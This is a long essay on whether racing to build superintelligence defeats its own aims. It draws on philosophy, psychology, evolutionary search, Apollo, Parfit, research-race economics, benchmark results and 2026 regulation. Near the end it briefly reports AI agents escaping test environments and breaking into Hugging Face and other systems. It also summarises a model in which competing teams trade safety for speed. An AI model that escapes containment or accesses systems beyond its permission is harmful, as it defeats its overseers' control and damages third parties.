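Some goals are harder to reach when people pursue them directly. Happiness is the usual example. If superintelligence were such a goal, racing towards it would be self-defeating even if no rival cheated, and the record of earlier arms races would hardly matter.

Direct pursuit fails for different reasons in different cases. Paying attention to a state of mind can spoil it, the obvious route may not lead to the goal, and other people can react in ways that cancel the gain. An argument that works for happiness may therefore not apply to superintelligence.

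### Happiness and sleep

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill described this problem from experience in his *Autobiography* (1873). By the age of twenty he had staked all his happiness on reforming the world. In the autumn of 1826 he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, and realised that he would not. Months of depression followed, which began to lift when he read a French writer's account of the death of the writer's own father and cried. Mill still believed that happiness was the purpose of life, but he wrote, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." He now thought that people reach happiness only by caring about something else, such as other people's welfare or an art.

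Mill's own crisis doesn't fit this conclusion very well. He had been working for a cause rather than chasing pleasure, much as he later recommended, and the crisis came when he found that he no longer cared whether the cause succeeded.

Sidgwick argued more carefully in *Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the desire for pleasure defeats its own aim if it becomes too dominant, which he called the "fundamental paradox of Hedonism." In one of his examples, most players of a competitive game don't care about winning before they start and play for the excitement, but they get the full excitement only if they want to win while playing. Someone who keeps checking how much fun he is having never becomes absorbed. Sidgwick thought the paradox hardly applied to passive pleasures, since a glutton obsessed with the pleasure of eating loses none of his appetite.

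Sidgwick also denied that the pursuit of pleasure is bound to fail. He called it "self-limiting", because a sensible person will put the goal out of mind for a while and return to it later. He thought this would be easy, since people often get so caught up in the means that they lose sight of the goal and even sacrifice it. That is a real danger in a race. Work on the American atomic bomb continued after the fear of a German one had proved groundless, and a government that races for security could also come to treat the lead as the goal. But this is the opposite of the hedonist's mistake, since it comes from thinking about the goal too little.

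In *States that are Essentially by-products*, the social theorist Jon Elster gives that name to a wider class of such cases, the mental and social states that "can only come about as the by-product of actions undertaken for other ends". Spontaneity is one of his examples, since anyone who tries to be spontaneous is no longer acting spontaneously. He called attempts to force such states an "excess of will". His claim is stronger than Sidgwick's, because trying to be spontaneous prevents spontaneity altogether, whereas pursuing pleasure too hard only reduces it. Sleep falls somewhere in between. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake, but they can bring sleep about on purpose by darkening the room or taking a pill.

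### Trying to be happy in the laboratory

Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*, tested the idea by playing people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, chosen because its complexity and dissonance would leave listeners unsure how it made them feel. One group only listened, another tried to feel as happy as possible, a third moved a slider throughout to show how happy they were, and a fourth did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after, and adjusted a drawing of a face between a frown and a smile. Using the slider lowered happiness on both the numerical scale and the face, while trying to be happy mainly lowered reported mood. The researchers called these results preliminary and noted that people who monitored their feelings might have judged them more accurately rather than become less happy.

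In the last week of 1999, they also asked 475 people how much they expected to enjoy New Year's Eve, then asked them afterwards how much they had enjoyed it. The night fell short of expectations for 83% of them. On a ten-point scale, the shortfall was 2.43 points for people who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small celebration, and 0.9 for those who had planned no celebration.

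Most of this pattern arises because people with high hopes have more room to be disappointed. In the researchers' analysis, each extra point of expected enjoyment went with 0.82 points more disappointment, so actual enjoyment was still about 0.18 points higher. A smaller result better suggests that pursuing enjoyment can reduce it. Among people with the same expectations and budget, those who planned to spend longer on preparations enjoyed the night less.

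In 2011 the psychologist Iris Mauss and her colleagues published a better-controlled test, *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* They worried that listeners told to be happy might guess what the experimenter wanted to find, so they told 70 young women that they were taking part in research on television. Half read an invented newspaper article claiming that happier people are more successful, healthier and more popular. The other half read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. In a pilot test, readers of the happiness article scored 4.6 on a seven-point scale of how much they valued happiness, against 4.0 for the others. After reading, each of the 70 women watched a two-minute film clip that was either happy or sad.

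Reading the happiness article made women react less positively to the happy clip, but not to the sad one. Their disappointment with their own feelings accounted for the effect. Mauss and colleagues had predicted that the effect would appear only with the happy clip, because people can blame a sad film for feeling flat but can't blame a happy one. Similarly, in a survey of 59 women in Denver, those who valued happiness more were less happy, but only if their lives had recently been fairly free of stress. Both samples were small, with about 17 women in each group of the film experiment.

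Later research has supported part of the finding and narrowed it. Zerwas and Ford (2021) describe a similar experiment in which people who had been led to value happiness felt lonelier after a film about intimacy. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, surveyed 683 Belgians and found that people who valued happiness highly were somewhat less satisfied with their lives and had more symptoms of depression. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* (2022) found that, among Spanish women, valuing happiness was linked to worse well-being on only one of three measures. The effect seems to depend on culture. Hansenne cites a comparison in which valuing happiness was associated with lower well-being in the United States (a correlation of −0.26) but with higher well-being in Russia (0.31) and East Asia (0.25). The comparison found no clear relationship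 in Germany.

People can also pursue happiness in ways that seem to work. The Belgians who planned their days around activities they expected to enjoy were happier than the rest, and this link was stronger than the harmful one. In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (2024), Zerwas, Ford, Mauss and colleagues separated aspiring to happiness from being concerned about how happy one is, and found that only the concern went with worse well-being. These surveys cannot show the direction of cause, since unhappy people have more reason to worry about happiness. But they fit the experiments if the harm comes from checking and judging one's feelings rather than from wanting to be happy.

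### Superintelligence is not a state of mind

In all these cases, people undermine their own goals by attending to how they feel. But an engineer who desperately wants a training run to succeed, and checks on it every hour, does not make the resulting system less capable. Mill, Sidgwick and Elster were not writing about machines, and this part of their reasoning does not apply to building them.

This pattern might extend to some of what people want superintelligence for. While depressed, Mill worried that if reformers succeeded in making everyone free and comfortable, life would lose its pleasures because no struggle would remain to sustain them. Anyone who hopes that superintelligence will bring a golden age should take that worry seriously. But it would arise equally if the world reached superintelligence slowly and by agreement, so it is not an objection to racing.

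### The robots that stopped looking for the exit

A goal can also be hard to reach directly because the route that seems to lead to it is a dead end. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm tested a population of these networks and let the highest-scoring ones reproduce with random changes, over many generations. The networks started simple and gradually gained connections.

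Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring. The ordinary way rewarded a robot for finishing close to the exit. Its score was b − d, where d was its final distance from the exit and b was a constant that kept the score positive. The other way, which they called novelty search, took no account of the exit and rewarded a robot for finishing somewhere new. Its score was

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

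where x is the robot's behaviour, here the place where it finished, and the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours μᵢ. The neighbours came from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual in their time. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and used the squared distance between finishing points. A robot that ended up in a crowded corner therefore scored badly, and one that reached an empty part of the maze scored well. The program checked whether a robot had reached the exit only so that it would know when to stop.

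In the harder of the two mazes, some dead ends lay close to the exit but on the wrong side of a wall. Robots rewarded for closeness to the exit collected there, because leaving a dead end took them further from the exit and lowered their scores. Rewarding closeness solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 for choosing at random which robots would reproduce and 39 for novelty search. In the easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and rewarding closeness about 56,000. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar pattern in other mazes. In the hardest of them, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness never did.

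Novelty search works well only under certain conditions. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could earn endless rewards by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, solving it in 2. The results also depend on what counts as new. When the program compared robots only by their distance from the exit, not by their location, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty search is better in general. They suggested using it to find a rough solution, then using a goal to refine that solution.

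*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) applies the idea to AI research, suggesting that searching for a fixed objective, as most of machine learning does, may limit what the field can achieve. Lehman and Stanley think the problem is worse for ambitious goals, because the early steps towards such a goal look less like it. Stanley told a workshop in 2014 that the stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product". His example was a picture of a skull that people had produced by breeding images on a computer, choosing the ones they found interesting. When he had a program select images for their likeness to the skull, the program failed to reproduce the skull in 30,000 generations. In their book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman add that jazz and blues led to rock and roll although nobody was trying to invent it.

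The history of AI gives them some support. Today's models are trained on graphics chips, which engineers first designed for video games. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, mainly to improve translation. A government that had set out in 1995 to build superintelligence would probably have funded neither. But almost any achievement involves some unplanned steps, so examples like these cannot show that direct pursuit usually fails. The results of past attempts at very ambitious goals also matter.

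### The Moon and cancer

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. At that point only one American had been to space, on a 15-minute flight. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed there on 20 July 1969. The programme had an explicit goal, a deadline and a rival, and it succeeded, although three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad in 1967.

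Apollo engineers already knew the basic physics, so they could list what was missing, such as a much larger rocket and a way to dock two spacecraft, and test most of it separately. They could also plan a detour. An early scheme called "direct ascent" would have landed a single large ship on the Moon and flown it home. In 1962 NASA chose instead to send down a small lander from a ship that stayed in lunar orbit. Docking there, far from any help, seemed to make the trip riskier and more complicated, but the plan greatly reduced the weight they had to launch. An algorithm that rewarded only closeness to the Moon would not have found it. People can choose to move away from a goal for a while in order to reach it, which the robots in the maze could not do.

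In 1971 President Richard Nixon called for the same kind of effort against cancer, and Congress passed the National Cancer Act. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, but this time nobody could list the missing parts. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke. The research was still worth paying for, but scientists could not work out from a deadline which experiments to do.

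Whether direct pursuit works therefore seems to depend on whether people can tell they are getting closer. In AI, their ability to tell has changed over time. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. The Japanese project built some working machines designed for formal logic, but the methods that later succeeded came from neural networks. Countries racing to build superintelligence in the 1980s could easily have spent all their money on the wrong methods.

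Since about 2020, developers have had a better guide. They can predict fairly accurately how much a model will improve at predicting text when they use more computing power and data, and models that improved at this have generally also become better at mathematics and programming. Predicting text is not the same as being intelligent, so this guide could still mislead developers, as closeness to the exit misled the robots. But systems descended from these models have now proved famous conjectures, which would be surprising if the approach were a dead end. The race could still slow progress by drawing money and talent away from a better approach, but that would result from how companies spend their money, not from the goal itself.

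### When others do the same

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes aims that suffer when one person pursues them from aims that suffer when everyone does. Parfit calls a theory about what to aim at "indirectly individually self-defeating" if a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will, on the whole, achieve them less well. Happiness is one of his examples. He sets aside failures that come from incompetence. There is no paradox when a thief keeps getting caught, for example, because he has made a mistake about his own interests.

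A theory is "directly collectively self-defeating" if each person does worse by its standards when everyone follows it successfully than when nobody does. Fishermen in an overfished sea are in this position. Each can catch more by fishing harder, but if all do so, each catches less. None of them has made a mistake, and the result does not depend on what they are thinking about.

Parfit also shows that someone who always does what is in fact best for himself, of the things he could do, cannot make his own life go worse by doing so. The same reasoning applies to a government. If racing leaves it worse off than restraint would have, then it misjudged its options, its rivals raced too and all of them lost as a result, or other governments treated it worse because they knew what kind of government it was.

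Parfit illustrates that third possibility with a story about a man whose car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver for miles would take him home for a reward, but the man can pay only once they get there. He never acts against his own interests and cannot lie convincingly, so the driver knows that he won't pay once he is home, and he spends the night in the desert. He would have done better if he were someone who kept promises even against his own interests.

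Parfit's story exposes a weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits once it is clearly going to win. After winning, the United States would have little to gain from keeping that promise, and China's leaders would know this when deciding whether to accept. They might go on racing, or do something worse, even though both sides would have preferred the deal. The more firmly American leaders insist that only winning matters, the harder it is for them to make a believable promise.

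The case in Parfit's book that most resembles a race to superintelligence is the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Many people had described it as a prisoner's dilemma. If only one side secretly developed new weapons, it might be able to dictate to the other, but if both did, they would stay equal at great expense. Parfit doubted that it was one. Each side could see most of what the other built and deployed, and it was not clear that research alone would let either dictate terms. They also faced the same choice repeatedly, so restraint by one side might lead to restraint by the other, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma neither side's choice affects the other's.

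If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, some of these doubts carry less weight. A research breakthrough could let one side dictate terms, and the other might never get another chance to compete. But that would be true only near the end of the race. For now, leading companies release new models every few months, and their rivals can study them and respond. The race still resembles the repeated contest that Parfit described, in which one side's restraint can influence the other. It may become a true prisoner's dilemma as the racers get closer to superintelligence, and if so, they have a better chance of agreeing to hold back now than later.

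How much a racer loses when its rivals speed up depends on what it wants. The economist Fred Hirsch observed in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better. Military security is partly like this, because it depends on a country's strength relative to its rivals. If China speeds up as much as the United States does, neither gains any security, and both have given up some caution. Prosperity depends less on this comparison, since a new medicine is just as useful to Americans if China has it too. Rivals' reactions therefore weaken the national security case for racing much more than the economic one, unless haste leads to a disaster that destroys both security and prosperity.

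Rivals do not always react, however. If Sakharov was right, Stalin would have built the hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did, and the Soviet biological weapons programme grew after the United States had given up its own. Stalin's crash programme to build an atomic bomb does look like a clear reaction to American success, since he ordered it two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Racing can defeat its own aims through rivals' reactions only to the extent that each side works harder because of what the other does.

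Parfit shows that people who share a single aim cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma over it, because whatever serves one person's aim serves the other's equally. The leading companies say they are building superintelligence for the benefit of everyone. If they shared that aim and agreed about the facts, it would not matter to them which company finished first. It does matter to them, so either their aims differ more than they admit, or each believes that the others would handle superintelligence less well. Parfit also points out that people with a shared aim can still get stuck when changing course together would help but changing alone would make things worse. But they have no reason to deceive each other, so they could resolve this by talking.

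## Whether racing delays the technology itself

Taken literally, the claim that the goal recedes means that superintelligence will arrive later because companies and states are racing to build it. Economists have modelled similar races between firms since the 1970s, and in their standard models, competition makes an invention arrive sooner.

### The arithmetic of a research race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined n identical firms competing for one prize. Each firm spends a sum x at the start, which buys it a yearly chance h(x) of success, and the first to succeed takes everything. The chance stays the same however long a firm has been working, so a firm on its own waits about 1/h years on average. Because the firms work independently, their chances add up, and the average wait for the first success is about

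1/(nh).

Suppose one team working alone has a 10% chance each year of building superintelligence. It would take about 10 years on average. If five teams race, and each has only an 8% chance because they keep secrets and repeat one another's work, the first success would come after about 2.5 years on average. The race would take longer than the lone team only if each team's yearly chance fell below 2%, less than a fifth of the lone team's.

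Loury found that each firm spends less as rivals join, since it is less likely to win, but that the combined chance of success still rises and the invention always comes earlier. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption, so that firms pay as they go until somebody wins rather than in advance. Each firm then spends more as rivals join, because going slowly risks losing the prize as well as time. AI companies face both kinds of cost, since they build data centers in advance but pay researchers and electricity bills as they go. In both models, the invention comes sooner when more firms compete.

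Loury criticized such races as wasteful because firms duplicate each other's work, each spends more than would be best for society, and too many enter. He thought, in effect, that firms hurry too much, which is close to the opposite of the claim that racing delays the technology.

The formula leaves out experience. In models of this kind, what a firm has already learned doesn't affect its chances, so no firm can ever be ahead (Doraszelski 2003). If experience does count, a follower will drop out even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it has some way to jump ahead, according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. The leader would then have little reason to hurry, and the race would lose most of its speed.

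That has not happened in AI, where companies often overtake each other. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on one index and level with it on another. And a race that shrank to one team would be no slower than a world with only one team from the start.

A better theoretical argument that racing causes delay is that chips and good researchers are limited. Suppose five teams had to split the resources the lone team would have had. If a team's chance of success grew with the square root of its resources, the five would still do better than the lone team, and would wait about 4.5 years. But if doubling a team's resources nearly tripled its chance, as might happen if only enormous training runs work, the five would wait about 22 years.

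In practice, though, racing has made total spending much larger. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts the AI sector's capital spending for the year at about $600 billion. Shareholders would be unlikely to give that much to a single company with no competitors and no deadline.

Google's history suggests that a leader without pressure from rivals is slow to release what it builds. By 2021, four years after its researchers introduced the transformer, Google had a capable conversational model called LaMDA. It did not offer the public a chatbot until March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Competition clearly brought the product forward, but it is less clear how much it sped up the underlying research, which Google was already doing.

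The formula's most serious weakness is that it treats the teams as independent. If all five follow the same mistaken idea, together they have little more chance of success than one team would.

### Did language models crowd out better ideas?

François Chollet, who created the well-known ARC-AGI reasoning tests, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the claim in October 2026.

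Chollet blamed OpenAI for ending the open publication of frontier research and for setting off a wave of excitement that drew nearly all the money and talent to large language models. He called these models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He recalled that in 2015 and 2016 perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they were exploring more directions. LeCun's doubts about language models imply a similar delay.

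Even if Chollet is right about 2015, the newcomers may not have slowed anything down. A thousand times as many people could produce little extra progress because the easy discoveries had already been made. The newcomers would have caused a delay only if their arrival had stopped people from making discoveries they would otherwise have made.

His estimate of a five-to-ten-year setback can also be checked, because a delay cannot begin before its cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Nobody had AGI at that point, so without OpenAI's influence it could have arrived in 2023 at the earliest. A five-year setback would therefore put AGI in 2028 at the earliest, and a ten-year setback in 2033, so his claim is false if anyone builds it before 2028.

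Chollet's tests have provided some evidence. The original ARC puzzles show a few examples of a pattern and ask the solver to apply it to a new case. Most people find them easy, and Chollet designed them so that memorising answers would not help. In the 2024 interview he said that existing technology had reached a plateau and that only new ideas would get past it. He was launching a $500,000 prize with Mike Knoop for the first team to reach 85%, and Knoop expected the puzzles to remain unsolved for years.

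Six months later OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5%, although it used far more computing power than the contest allowed. Chollet changed his assessment at once. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has since published two harder versions. The second uses more difficult puzzles. The third puts the AI into an unfamiliar game without instructions, where it must work out the rules and the aim. Chollet said in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that even the best models scored below 1% on the third version, and he told another magazine that any rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose rapidly, in less than six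 months. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and its other published results, and from a 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced the second version.

| Test | Early score | Later score | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 95.8% |
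| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (all models, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 100% |

On the third test's standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing an "AGI era" based on the higher score. That is a reasonable complaint about marketing, but it doesn't support Chollet's claim, since both scores came from the kind of model he had called an off-ramp. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on that measure.

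Mathematics provides stronger evidence, because no one can have designed the problem to suit the machine. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years, so Claude could not have found one in its training data.

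Chollet was right that language models needed more than memorisation. In 2024 he said that their main limitation was that they could not adapt to a new problem while working on it, and he recommended adding a deeper search for solutions. Models since o3 spend time working through each problem. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, notes with satisfaction that Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays, which he had urged the field to pursue for nearly a decade. But the companies in the race found these improvements and added them to language models rather than starting again.

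Progress has also sped up since Chollet spoke. Wiblin cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks. It rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Other measures show a smaller acceleration. Wiblin attributes the sudden improvement in AI agents in late 2025 to more data, more computing power and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He saw no progress on continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, which many sceptics had thought essential.

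Someone who agrees with Chollet can still point out that these successes come mostly where a computer can check the answer. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize does not consider Astra AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear endings. Wiblin considers the difference between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions about when AGI will arrive. If language models never learn to handle messy work, the companies' focus on them will have delayed AGI.

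A shared dead end would have to last a long time for racing to delay the technology. Suppose there is an even chance that the approach shared by all five teams in the earlier example is a dead end. If the approach works, they wait 2.5 years. If it doesn't, they lose some years before changing course, and then wait 2.5 years. The dead end would have to take up more than 15 years for them to finish later, on average, than a lone team that chose correctly from the start. Companies that can already see which tasks their models fail at, and that would make a lot of money by fixing this, are unlikely to take that long.

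They also have alternatives to turn to. Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to pursue their own approach, and LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to start a company that builds models of the physical world. Spending just 1% of the sector's $600 billion on ideas like theirs would come to $6 billion a year.

The end of open publication has probably slowed progress somewhat. Knoop argued that open research had produced the transformer, and that companies were now counting on making the next breakthrough by themselves. But their secrets haven't lasted long. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results. A delay of a few months in the spread of an idea reduces each team's chance by far less than four fifths.

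### The race of the 1980s

A race can also slow a technology by raising expectations too high. Governments and investors spend heavily while they expect a quick victory. When it doesn't come, they withdraw, and they may stay away longer than if they had expected less.

AI went through this after Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in April 1982. The project's computers were meant to reason and to converse with their users. Japanese companies were already taking the car and memory chip markets from American ones, and many Americans feared computing would be next. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck made that warning famous in their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983).

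In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published a plan to spend $600 million over five years on a Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency promised the armed forces a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. Britain started the Alvey Programme the same year, with about £350 million from government and industry.

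None of these programmes achieved its most ambitious goals. The American vehicle followed a road at about three kilometres an hour in its first public demonstration, in 1985. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, sharply cut its AI funding. The market for specialised AI computers also collapsed in 1987, because ordinary workstations could run the same programs more cheaply. The Japanese project had cost more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) when it ended in 1992, and the American one had cost about $1 billion by 1993. For years afterwards, many researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence".

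The loss of funding probably didn't delay AI much. A lot of the money would have gone to the wrong methods, and work on neural networks continued without it. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. The Strategic Computing Initiative itself helped pay for ALVINN, a small network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University.

These networks lacked computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012, ran on two consumer graphics cards. Each card could do several hundred times as many calculations per second as the fastest supercomputer of 1985. No AI budget of the late 1980s could have paid for that much computing power. The cuts did not slow chip development, because people were buying chips for other reasons.

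A richer field might have started using graphics cards earlier. Nvidia made its cards much easier to program for scientific work in 2007, five years before AlexNet. Part of that gap was due to the poor reputation of neural networks, but that reputation came as much from the success of rival methods as from the failures of the 1980s. So the delay was at most five years, and probably much less.

Any delay from the bust also has to be weighed against the speedup from the boom. Suppose the boom doubles the yearly chance of building superintelligence from 10% to 20% for five years, and the bust that follows cuts it to 5%. The bust would then have to last ten years to cancel out the boom.

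### The market fall of 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters described investors' worries about how companies would pay for AI and what they would earn from it. Some also thought that the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, would slow the construction of data centers. On 4 December the Nasdaq was slightly lower than it had been on 5 November.

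This fall is small compared with the dot-com bust, when the Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 while internet use kept growing. Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money, but they can keep using the chips they already have.

AI companies also have far more customers than they did in 1987. In July 2026 Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to exceed $200 billion by the end of December. Demand was so strong that the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since the previous December. Yet he estimated that the sector's new data centers would have to bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return, much more than they were earning. A serious bust is therefore possible, even if the fall so far isn't one.

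A bust would slow progress mainly by slowing the growth of computing power, which Wiblin says is tripling every year. If growth dropped to 50% a year for two years and then recovered, the world would reach later levels of computing power about 15 months later than if the boom had continued. But companies would have bought fewer chips without a race, so even after a bust the world could still have more computing power than it would have had without one.

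### Lawsuits, regulators and the public

Racing could also provoke governments, courts or voters into stopping it. The most forceful intervention so far came from an administration that wants to win the race. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats these interventions as licensing in practice, although the government calls its framework voluntary.

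A licensing system could slow every new product, but releasing a model is different from doing the research behind the next one. The June order concerned models that Anthropic had already finished. By the end of November the company had released a newer flagship, and one of its mathematicians had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the order delayed superintelligence at all, it was probably by less than 19 days. The same goes for companies' own decisions to hold products back. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

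California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate and made it foreseeable that its agents would break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit is less than three weeks old and has not yet delayed anything. A court could eventually order OpenAI to change how it trains or tests its models. But large cases often take years, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

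There is even less delay to measure in Europe. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month, because both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing European customers would leave a company with less to spend on research, but it could still train models in the United States. Some lawyers also argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover this kind of testing.

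A serious accident could bring a much stronger reaction, as it did for nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities did not begin building another reactor for more than 30 years. The accident was only part of the reason. Utilities had already been cancelling orders for several years because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. France kept building, and by 1990 it got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors. A backlash against AI in one country could similarly determine who builds superintelligence without delaying it much, unless the accident frightened every country capable of building it.

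Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, also argues that slowing progress would not stop it. If an intelligence explosion is possible, halving the pace might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. The newsletter treats this as a reason to doubt that slowing down is worth much, though people who think safety research needs more time might greatly value a five-year delay. Whether racing delays the technology depends on the pace from which the slowdown begins. If progress is now two to three times as fast as it was before September 2024, a backlash that halved it would leave it at least as fast as it was then.

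### How much delay would be enough

None of these causes seems large enough on its own to make a race slower than no race, but they could occur together. In the earlier example, the five teams expected to succeed after 2.5 years. A backlash that halved their pace from the start would double that to five years, and a two-year slump like the one just described would add about 15 months. They would still finish nearly four years before the lone team. Only a long dead end on top of these delays, or a complete halt, would reverse the order. The results of the past two years make a dead end less likely than it seemed when Chollet described one.

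So racing probably does not delay the technology itself. Language models may still stall short of superintelligence, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. But anyone who says that racing causes delay needs to explain why progress sped up as the race intensified.

The claim would also be an odd reason to oppose the race, because most critics think superintelligence is coming too soon and would welcome a delay. A delay should worry only racers who want the technology quickly, and even they want it only if it does what they intend. If companies save time by doing less to make their systems safe, a race could bring the first superintelligence forward by several years and still delay the first controllable one, perhaps permanently.

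## How competition lowers the effort put into safety

A developer that spends six months testing a model gives its rivals six months to catch up. If every developer worries about this, all of them may test less than they would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, which later researchers have extended.

### A race in which safety costs speed

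In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

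Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The variable μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, the most skilled team possible is ahead of the least skilled by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

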